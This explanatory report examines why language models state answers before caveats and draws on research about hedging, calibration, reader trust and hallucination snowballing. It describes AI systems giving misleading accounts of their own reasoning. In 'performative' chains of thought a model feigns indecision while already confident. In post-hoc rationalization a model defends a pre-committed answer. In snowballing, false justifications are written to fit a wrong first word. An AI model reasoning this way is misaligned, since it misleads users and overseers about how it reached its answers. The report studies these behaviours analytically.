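# Why autoregressive language models answer first and add caveats afterward

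## How a model writes an answer, and three explanations for late caveats

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their replies often open with an answer and only afterwards signal that it may be wrong or incomplete. This report calls any such signal a caveat, whether it is an "I think", a reminder that the writer is an AI, a correction or a percentage. Research on how language models reason suggests three explanations for why caveats come late, and these lead to different predictions.

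A small example shows the orders that are possible. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked a model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800. The answer is 8, the squares of 21 to 28. But 400 is itself a square, and anyone who counts it gets 9. A model could reply in any of these ways:

- Caveat first: "It depends on whether 400 itself counts. If it does not, there are 8."
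- Caveat last: "There are 8. That leaves out 400 itself, which is also a square."
- Reasoning first: "The square root of 400 is 20, and the square root of 800 is a little over 28. That leaves the squares of 21 to 28, so there are 8."

A reader who finishes the answer loses little with any of these orders, but the order matters more for the model because of how it produces text.

### Writing one token at a time

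Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get the next token, the program runs all the text so far through a neural network. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "There are", for instance, the network might give "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.3. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network to get the next token.

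Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write the process as a product:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole text, xᵢ is its i-th token, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Every factor looks backwards only. With Q for the question, A for the answer and C for the caveat, a caveat-last reply has the probability

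p(A | Q) × p(C | Q, A)

and a caveat-first reply has the probability

p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C).

In the caveat-last reply, the caveat's wording can depend on the answer but cannot influence it, because the model writes the answer first. Reasoning written after an answer cannot influence it either. An answer-first reply to the question about squares has to produce "8" before the text contains a single square root, so any work behind that token happens inside the network, without written intermediate results. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) points out that in left-to-right models, the order of the text determines which tokens can influence which. Masked diffusion models avoid this restriction because they can fill in the positions of a text in other orders.

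The model also can't delete a token it has written. If a reply begins "There are 9" and the working that follows arrives at 8, the 9 stays in the reply and in the input to every later forward pass. The model can only retract it in a later sentence.

The formula holds for any set of probabilities over texts, including those of a model that always puts its caveats first, so it does not make caveats late. The answer can also be influenced by what is to come, because the prompt may already announce it. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) describes an answer-first reply as two draws. The model draws the answer from the question and an instruction to answer first and justify afterwards. It then draws the justification from the question, the instruction and the answer. The instruction to justify can therefore affect the answer, although the justification itself cannot.

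### Four kinds of caveat

Caveats differ in how much they depend on the answer, so a late hedge and a late correction may have different causes.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership in a category is a matter of degree and that hedges make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. They also cite Fraser's later account, in which hedges let speakers signal how committed they are to the truth of a statement. English hedges often come before what they weaken. In "there are probably 8", the word "probably" is part of the input from which the model produces the number, so a hedge doesn't have to come late. A hedge may also express politeness rather than doubt, especially towards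 someone of higher status, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. The human text that models learn from contains both uses.

A disclaimer is a statement of limits that isn't tied to any particular claim, such as "I may be wrong about obscure topics". *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice that models give, classifies a statement as a disclaimer if it says the model is an AI, is not a doctor or is not qualified to give medical advice. It separately counts recommendations to consult a professional, which is sensible because seeing a doctor can be good advice however certain the answer is. A model can produce a disclaimer before the answer exists, and the same sentence would fit at the start or end of almost any reply on the subject. When a disclaimer comes last, it is probably not because the model had to produce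 its answer first.

Corrections take back or amend something already in the text, so they come late by definition. They often open with "Wait", which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) lists among the most common first words of several models. An explanation of corrections has to cover why the model wrote the error and whether it will detect it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a "blind spot", where a model fails to fix an error in its own output but reliably fixes the identical error when the prompt presents it as someone else's.

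The remaining kind is the confidence score, a number or a category such as "almost certain" that states how likely the answer is to be right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a score's position determines what it can measure. A score at the start can draw only on the question, so it estimates

P(correct | question),

the chance that the model will solve the problem. A score at the end estimates

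P(correct | question, reasoning, answer),

the chance that this particular answer is right. A model might reasonably give 80% before it starts on the squares and 30% afterwards, if its working had turned out muddled. Moving a score from the end of a reply to the beginning therefore changes the quantity as well as the layout.

Researchers judge such scores by their calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to a set of answers, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration alone is a weak test because, as Finlay and colleagues point out, a model that reported its average accuracy as its confidence on every question would look well calibrated, but its scores would not help identify which answers to distrust.

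### The three explanations

Left-to-right writing could explain late caveats in two ways. In the "no taking back" version, the model writes an answer early, the text that follows reveals a problem, and the model adds a caveat because it cannot erase the answer. In the "check afterwards" version, the answer may be as good as the model can make it, but the model cannot evaluate the answer until it has written it, so the caveat comes afterward.

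The "check afterwards" form depends on what a model's confidence consists of. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, borrow a distinction from decision neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the same signal that produced the decision, which in a language model would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, which can detect an error even after the model has committed to that answer. Waiting to check would help much only on the second-order account, because a readout of the token probabilities would be available as soon as the model produced the answer, and checking later would add nothing.

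Post-hoc rationalization means producing an explanation to fit an answer reached without it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where something determines the model's answer before its written reasoning begins, and call that answer "pre-committed". Applying this idea to caveats is an inference. If the explanation argues for the answer without testing it, doubts would naturally come only after the argument, and they may never appear.

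An explanation that follows an answer is not by itself evidence of rationalization. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which someone asks a model which number it chose earlier, and the model replies "7". The question added new tokens to the input, and the model may have chosen 7 only after processing them. The paper uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report or explanation as proof that the choice or reason existed earlier. Showing rationalization requires evidence that the model already had the answer before it began the explanation.

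Trained style is a habit of wording or order that comes from training examples, rewards or instructions, regardless of what the model knows. Ulmer and colleagues trace such habits to each stage of training. Models first learn from large collections of text, where the words for doubt vary by genre. Instruction tuning then trains them on sample requests and replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of reply that people preferred. Their survey covers how models word doubt, but a model could pick up a habit of order in the same way. Plenty of human writing puts the conclusion first. Yu and colleagues mention the Minto pyramid principle, a rule that conclusions should precede arguments, and data formats whose fields a model must fill in a fixed order. Some developers also publish instructions about caveats.

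These explanations can be true together. Training might teach a model to answer first, and left-to-right writing might then make that habit costly.

### Reasoning models and the order on the screen

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long one before they reply, and Engels and colleagues report that most leading systems are now reasoning models. Users often do not see the chain of thought. Anthropic's newer Claude models, for example, think by default but leave the thinking text out of the response unless a developer requests it, according to the company's documentation. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text before the final answer, and software then routes that text into a separate stream.

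The product formula still applies to this longer text, but the user sees only the end of it. A reply that opens with "There are 8" may follow several hundred hidden tokens about square roots, including a first attempt at 9 and its correction. The reply looks answer-first to the user even though the model generated the reasoning first. Visible text can also come before the deeper reasoning. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, suggests asking for a short preamble so that the user waits less.

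Even the full chain of thought may not reflect the computation that determines the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "performative" when a model is already strongly confident in its final answer internally but keeps writing as if it were undecided. Detecting this requires more than reading the text.

Forced answering cuts off a model's reasoning at some point and makes it answer immediately. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the first few sentences of the reasoning, insert the marker that ends the thinking, add the opening words of an answer and let the model complete it. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. Commitment is the point from which the answer no longer changes. The method shows what the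 model would answer if stopped there, but it doesn't quite show that the model already held that answer, because the inserted words are new input.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network during a forward pass. It can predict the coming answer, for example, or the chance that the answer is right. The model doesn't have to write any extra text, so a probe can work at the last token before the reply begins. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. To test whether the network uses it, researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

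### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of each explanation in its pure form.

| Explanation | If the order is reversed | If hidden reasoning comes first | If the instructions change | If researchers look for doubt before the first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right: no taking back | With reasoning first, answers improve and fewer need correcting | Corrections move into the hidden text | The caveat can move, but only prior working improves the answer | Little trace of problems that later text brings up |
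| Left to right: check afterwards | An early caveat reflects the difficulty of the question and misses errors in the answer | The model can check a draft, so a specific caveat can open the reply | The caveat can move forward but becomes less accurate | At most a sign that the question is hard |
| Post-hoc rationalization | The answer stays the same | The hidden reasoning also defends an answer that was there at its start | The explanation changes and the answer does not | The answer itself is readable; doubt may or may not be |
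| Trained style | The caveat moves and is as accurate as before | Late caveats persist | The order follows the instruction | Doubt may be readable even where the text shows none |

Reversing the order can mean moving either the reasoning or the caveat ahead of the answer. Moving the reasoning is a fairly direct test of two explanations, because answers should improve if the cause is left-to-right writing and stay the same if it is rationalization. This test does not measure caveats directly, so any conclusion about them is an inference.

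Hidden reasoning helps distinguish the effects of left-to-right writing from those of trained style. A reasoning model has usually had room to draft and check an answer before it writes the first visible word. If it still puts the caveat at the end, trained style is a better explanation than the lack of an earlier chance to find the caveat. Tests that change the instructions are harder to interpret. If the model moves the caveat to the front when asked, and the caveat stays as accurate as before, that points to style. But the instruction is part of the model's input, so changing it can change the answer for reasons unrelated to order.

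Before writing the first word, a model could register that a topic is obscure and still be unable to tell whether the answer it is about to write is wrong. A probe that detects the obscurity is therefore compatible with the "check afterwards" explanation. That explanation would be weakened if a probe could predict, before the model had written any answers, which of several equally hard questions it would answer correctly.

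## How often answers carry a caveat, and what it tells the reader

The three explanations concern caveats that a model writes, but many wrong answers have none. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *Wrong with Confidence*, registering their hypotheses before scoring any responses. They recorded the doubt that appeared unprompted in the models' answers, which is what an ordinary user sees, rather than asking the models how confident they were.

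### Hedges on right and wrong answers

The researchers asked five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). Each question had a complete form and an underspecified form that left out its main subject. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same, so a model that answered the second form had to guess which chief the question meant. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, so the models had little or no hidden text in which to draft an answer.

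Two raters sorted the wording of the answers into three levels. "Hedged" covered phrases such as "I think" and "might", "qualified" covered plain statements and words such as "likely" and "generally", and "assertive" covered words such as "definitely". Many readers would call "likely" a hedge, so the study undercounts hedges somewhat. The raters agreed only moderately at first. After rereading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed on all 359 responses that both had coded.

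Most wrong answers (75.3%) carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of wrong answers, against 11.1% of right ones), so a hedge was some evidence of an error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Readers had good reason to doubt a hedged answer, but the absence of a hedge gave them little reason to trust one. The 40.2% depends on how hard the questions were. This set was hard, with some questions written to trigger common misconceptions and 14 that referred to answer options the models never saw.

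Sadi and colleagues summarize the value of the hedges with a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose someone picks one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guesses that the one with more doubtful wording is wrong, tossing a coin if the wording is equally doubtful. The AUROC is the chance that this guess is correct. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The hedging rates allow a rough calculation:

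- Only the wrong answer has a hedge in 0.247 × 0.889, or about 22%, of pairs.
- Only the right answer has a hedge in 0.753 × 0.111, or about 8%, of pairs.
- The remaining 70% are ties, and the coin toss gets half of them right.

That gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The study's own figure, which also separates assertive answers from qualified ones, is 0.56. Most of the weakness comes from the ties, because the most common wording is the same for right and wrong answers.

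### The missing context

In the study, the models attempted to answer 471 of the underspecified questions, but first named the subject they were assuming, or mentioned the missing context, in only 27 cases (5.7%). The researchers counted these cases by matching strings of text, so they may have missed unusual wordings. They give no corresponding figure for notices that came after the answer, so the study does not show that late notices were common.

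Underspecified questions are a useful test of the "check afterwards" explanation because the problem is visible before the answer exists. A model can detect that the question never named the chief before it writes "Apache". The models detected the gap at least some of the time, since they asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of these questions. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to underspecified questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

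Left-to-right writing does not explain why a model would omit a warning it could have given from the question alone. A habit of answering directly would explain the omission, and so would a failure to detect the gap in those questions. The instruction to be concise may also have contributed. Sadi and colleagues tested only behaviour, so their results cannot separate these causes.

The same models answered 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. When users gave no identity, 90.8% of these answers contained a safety caveat, while only about 17% of the attempted factual answers contained a hedge. The difference is consistent with caveats being a trained style that the topic triggers, but it is also hard to answer a question about a danger without mentioning the danger.

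Medical disclaimers have also become much rarer. According to eMarketer, a market research company, researchers who asked medical questions found a warning in 26% of outputs from 2022 and 1% of those from 2025. Language models wrote from left to right throughout that period, so the drop must have other causes, such as changes in training or instructions.

### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

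A model that says "perhaps" when it is nearly certain could still be informative if it hedged consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence.

To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and used another language model to judge which of the new responses contradicted the sentence. With K extra responses, the confidence is

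1 − (number of contradicting responses) / K.

If 2 of 10 extra responses contradict a sentence, its confidence score is 0.8. Averaging this score over every sentence in which a model used "I think" gives the confidence that the phrase indicates for that model on that set of questions. The score measures how consistent the model's responses are, so a mistake can score high if the model repeats it every time.

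Each phrase indicated a fairly consistent level of confidence within one type of task. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set of questions, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied the average to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned what "I think" meant in a model's answers about one subject could be misled by it in another.

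The phrases also differed little from one another in the confidence they stood for. For most of the models, whether a sentence had a hedge was more informative than which hedge it had. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. When they removed that category, the rank correlation between tasks (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such drop.

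Terranova and colleagues compared hedges with other signals of confidence in seven languages, using 23 model variants of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence in four ways: the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer, how often it chose the same answer in ten attempts, the hedge it wrote, and the percentage it stated. The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated attempts, then hedges, then stated percentages, which tended to be multiples of five.

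The best signal in that comparison was available when the model produced its answer, and the signal became less accurate when the model put it into words. This is evidence against the idea that a useful sign of doubt can exist only after the model finishes its answer, but it applies mainly to multiple-choice questions. In a smaller check with open-ended questions, hedges were slightly better calibrated than the average probability of the answer's tokens, a measure that partly reflects how fluent the text is. Instruction tuning made stated confidence better calibrated and the internal signals worse calibrated, so the match between words and confidence is partly a product of training.

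Readers also interpret hedges differently, so even a model that used them consistently would give different readers different impressions. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence they read into hedged answers that another model had written. The ranges averaged between 22 and 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than most other groups, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones.

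### How readers respond to doubt

Hedges can still make people more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the internet before deciding.

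The original answers opened with "Yes" or "No". In the hedged versions, the researchers replaced that word with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Participants in the two hedging groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
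|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the system was wrong half the time.

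The first-person group was more accurate than people who never saw a hedge (63.9% correct), both on questions where the system hedged (75.7%) and on questions where it did not (73.6%). Seeing occasional hedges may have made the group warier of the system in general, and its members also reported less desire to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate when a wrong answer carried a hedge (52.0%, against 43.6% without one) and slightly less accurate when a right answer did (89.2%, against 92.2%).

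These hedges always came at the start of the answer. The experiment compared them with no hedge, and adding the hedge also removed the blunt "Yes" or "No". The experiment therefore cannot show whether "Yes" followed by "but I'm not sure" would have worked as well.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 people on medical questions of the same kind and varied how finely the display broke down the uncertainty. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, another a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, a third red shading on individual words, and a fourth no uncertainty at all.

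Scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One of them said the tool had already summarized all the key information. Shading on words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The single bar had no reliable effect on agreement or checking, though it made people slightly less confident in their own answers. Accuracy stayed between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

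More precise warnings did not lead to better decisions in this experiment. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of this result. A model produced the scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfidence in the scores may have made them less useful.

### Warnings before and after the answer

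No published experiment appears to have compared warnings placed before and after an AI's answer while keeping their wording and appearance the same. The closest is a small study, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), which collected 378 sets of ratings from 52 people who were shown short advisory texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had either no disclaimer, a plain one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a prominent banner at the top.

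On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion at 3.23 for the plain ending, 3.40 for the bold ending and 3.26 for the banner. The differences were not statistically significant. Position also varied with visual emphasis, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The rating itself is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said they had more confidence in the AI because it seemed aware of its limits.

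*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues) reports a larger experiment, with 1,500 people, on the effects of disclosing that AI wrote a public health message. Disclosure at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but it preserved the credibility of the institution behind the message. The timing of a notice can evidently matter to readers, but these results may not apply to caveats, which tell readers that an answer may be wrong rather than who wrote it.

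The question matters in practice for health searches. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprint of a 2026 Guardian investigation, reports that the AI summaries above Google's search results showed no disclaimer when medical advice first appeared. Users had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text to find the warning, which was in smaller, lighter type. Google said that the summaries tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information.

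MIT professor Pat Pataranutaporn told the Guardian that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust and that leaving them out of the first view is dangerous, MIT News reports. This is his expert judgment, and no experiment has tested it on these summaries. The case does show that a company's page design can put a warning last, where people who read only the first view never see it.

Records of real conversations could show how often caveats come last, but the large studies have not measured this. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. They searched the responses for wording patterns that express uncertainty and found them in 62% of Grok's. They then used a language model to classify whether the user continued without comment, asked for support or disputed the answer.

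Uncertain wording was associated with slightly more checking. Users were 1.10 times as likely to ask for support, rather than go on without comment, after a response with such wording as after one without it, and 1.04 times as likely to dispute the answer. The wording may not have caused the checking, since it may appear more often on questions that people would have checked anyway. The data leave out the last answer in every conversation and any checking users did elsewhere.

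Biswas and Lin recorded whether a response contained uncertain wording or a disclaimer, but not where in the response it appeared. To measure position, researchers would have to locate the first statement of the answer and the first caveat in each response, and count hedges, disclaimers and corrections separately. They would also need to record whether the model had done hidden reasoning before responding. Nobody appears to have published such a count for a large set of ordinary conversations, so the share of caveats that come after the answer is unknown.

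## Yes-or-no questions answered in the first word

The first word of a reply to a yes-or-no question usually gives the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, published before the first reasoning models, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used such questions to study what a model writes after a wrong first word. The model usually wrote a false justification, which it usually rejected when the researchers asked about it separately. They called this hallucination snowballing, a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact. The experiment did not measure caveats, so any conclusion about them is an inference.

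### Three sets of 500 questions

All the questions in a set had the same correct answer so that a wrong reply would contain a specific, checkable claim.

- **Primes.** The model had to say whether a number was prime. All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always Yes. A model that said No would typically offer factors.
- **Senators.** The model had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The answer was always No, and a wrong reply would name a senator.
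- **Flights.** The prompt listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The answer was always No, and a wrong reply would describe a route that included a flight not on the list.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), always taking the most probable next token. The first token was Yes or No in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Many of the other replies gave the answer within a few words, as in "There is no record of a U.S. Senator". GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

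Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claim from each justification in a new session, without the original answer in the input. For example, when asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 had said No and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. In the new session, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false justifications in this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67.37%. The averages hide large differences between the sets.

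| Model and question set | Wrong answers out of 500 | Share of false justifications rejected separately | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 374 | 92.5% | 37 |
| GPT-4, senators | 435 | 74.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4, flights | 442 | 94.3% | 21 |
| ChatGPT, primes | 339 | 36.9% | 2 |
| ChatGPT, senators | 153 | 68.6% | 0 |
| ChatGPT, flights | 410 | 96.6% | 139 |

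ChatGPT's 68.6% looks like a mistake. The paper gives the count as 98 of 153, which is 64.1% and would lower the model's average to about 66%.

A model's justification can be distorted to fit the first word of its answer. Asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. It then correctly stated that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, it said his college was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania.

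The "no taking back" explanation accounts for only part of this behaviour, because it predicts that the model will correct itself once a problem becomes apparent. GPT-4 could reject most of these claims in isolation, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it admitted a mistake and revised its answer in only a limited number of cases. In most replies it went on to defend the answer, as post-hoc rationalization predicts.

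Zhang, Press and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to continue a text consistently with what it already contains. In a later version of their paper (2024), they suggest that this comes from the training data. People fix mistakes while drafting, so finished texts contain few examples of writers correcting themselves. A model trained on these texts may learn to treat whatever is already written as correct.

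Later work on models that interpret images supports the idea that earlier errors cause later ones. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that open models' performance fell by at least 31% after a hallucination, and the models made false claims they would not otherwise have supported.

### What one forward pass can compute

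Zhang and colleagues expected these errors because the questions tend to make the model answer first, and because they believed that finding the right answer takes more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows.

To follow a route of connecting flights, a program has to know where one flight lands before it can look for the next. Language models of this kind are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers in which each layer works on the output of the one before. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers, so one forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Written reasoning raises this limit because every new token brings another forward pass that can use the results already in the text.

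The formal version of the argument uses a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers that store numbers with limited precision. In one forward pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, provided its width may grow at a moderate rate. Connectivity, the general form of the flight question, is at least as hard as every problem in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory. If one forward pass could solve connectivity for maps of any size, TC⁰ would contain all of L, and every problem in L would be parallelizable to a surprising degree. The argument relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory that TC⁰ does not contain all of L.

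The argument is weaker for primes. If a single pass could test numbers of any size, primality testing would belong to L, which would be surprising but would not by itself make the two classes equal. Zhang and colleagues do not apply the theorem to the senator questions, because the difficulty there is searching through remembered facts.

The theorem also concerns problems that grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only above some level of difficulty. The questions they tested were small. In the flight set, each starting city led to only six others, all within two flights. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large network to store in principle. So the theorem makes it plausible that answering in the first word causes errors, but it does not prove that GPT-4 had to fail on these questions.

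### Asking for the reasoning first

The researchers also added "Let's think step by step" to each question, a standard prompt for making a model reason before it answers. GPT-4's errors fell from 1,251 of 1,500 questions to 58, and ChatGPT's fell from 902 to 141. If the models' answers had been fixed before they wrote anything, reasoning first should have made little difference.

Snowballed claims still appeared in most of the remaining errors, 55 of GPT-4's 58 and 123 of ChatGPT's 141. In one reply, ChatGPT stated that three flights left city E when only two did, then used the nonexistent flight in its route. A false step in the reasoning can evidently lead to further errors, much as a false first word can. Even so, the number of GPT-4 replies with snowballed claims fell from 1,086 to 55.

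The step-by-step prompt was less effective with another model and with three-part questions. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues also tested the open-weight model LLaMA-2-70B-chat, and its error total barely changed, from 1,000 to 1,003. They then grouped the original kinds of question in threes, asking, for example, which of three states had ever had a senator from a certain university. Even with the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 60.2% of these wrong and GPT-4 56.9%. The researchers read the replies and found that the models were again committing to answers too early. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a three-part question also offers more chances for error.

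Another experiment in the 2024 version comes closer to letting a model take back its first word. Ordinary generation extends a single text, while beam search extends several candidates at once, ten in this case, and drops those that become improbable compared with the others. If LLaMA-2 had assigned low probability to its false justifications, candidates that opened with the right answer could have overtaken the rest. Beam search reduced its errors on primes from 248 to 176 but raised those on senators from 265 to 365, and its total number of errors stayed at 1,000. This is a limited test of whether a model can reconsider, because all ten candidates may open with the same word and the search favours probable texts, which may not be true.

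### A leaning towards one answer

GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly, while random guessing would have got about half right, so a lack of computing steps cannot fully explain its errors. It must also have been biased towards the wrong answer, which was No for primes and Yes for senators and flights. Because every question in a set had the same correct answer, the experiment cannot distinguish this bias from a failed attempt to work out the answer.

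Critics raised this objection in 2023 against a different test of prime numbers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave 500 primes to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the share labelled correctly fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had deteriorated. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a further test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite, regardless of the number. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On this evidence, the versions guessed differently but were about equally poor at testing primes.

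A larger test gave a less extreme result. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is Getting Dumber at Basic Math* reports that on 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the June figure looks like guessing, though the March figure is harder to explain that way.

Zhang and colleagues' prime set has the same weakness, although the criticism was not about their work. When they repeated their experiment in March 2024, GPT-4 wrongly answered No for 494 of the 500 primes. No is also the better guess without any calculation, because only about 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime.

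The same leaning towards No could inflate the results of the separate check, because the model again had to say No to reject a false factor. A model that always denied that a random number was divisible by 13 would be right 12 times out of 13. GPT-3.5's results changed in a way consistent with a stronger leaning towards No. Between the 2023 and 2024 runs, its errors on primes rose from 339 to 473, and the share of false factors it rejected rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues report no matching test with true claims, such as real factors of composite numbers, which would have shown whether the models could tell true claims from false ones.

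The flight and senator sets are better evidence that the models could recognize their mistakes. In these sets, a model had to say Yes to the original question and No to the false claim, so a preference for one word cannot explain both answers. A single flight is also easy to look up in the list. But a bias that varied with the kind of question could still produce both answers, and ruling that out would require testing the models on true claims.

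Some of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning is doubtful for the same reason. AI as Normal Technology quotes a reply in which GPT-4 listed the possible prime divisors of 19997, up to 139, and said that none divides it, but showed no divisions. The essay argues that the models usually appeared to carry out the procedure without doing so. A model that always answered "prime" this way would get full marks on a set containing only primes. GPT-4's errors on primes may therefore have fallen from 374 to 37 partly because it switched from guessing "composite" to guessing "prime". Experiments that reverse the order of answer and reasoning on questions with varied answers avoid this problem.

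### The human habit of answering first

Even if the argument from complexity theory is right, it explains only why an early answer is likely to be wrong, not why a model answers early. Zhang and colleagues attribute the order to a human habit. In English and many other languages, people often say yes or no before they explain, and Zhang and colleagues expected models to do the same, especially after instruction tuning. On this account, answering first is a style learned in training, and it makes errors more likely because the model writes from left to right.

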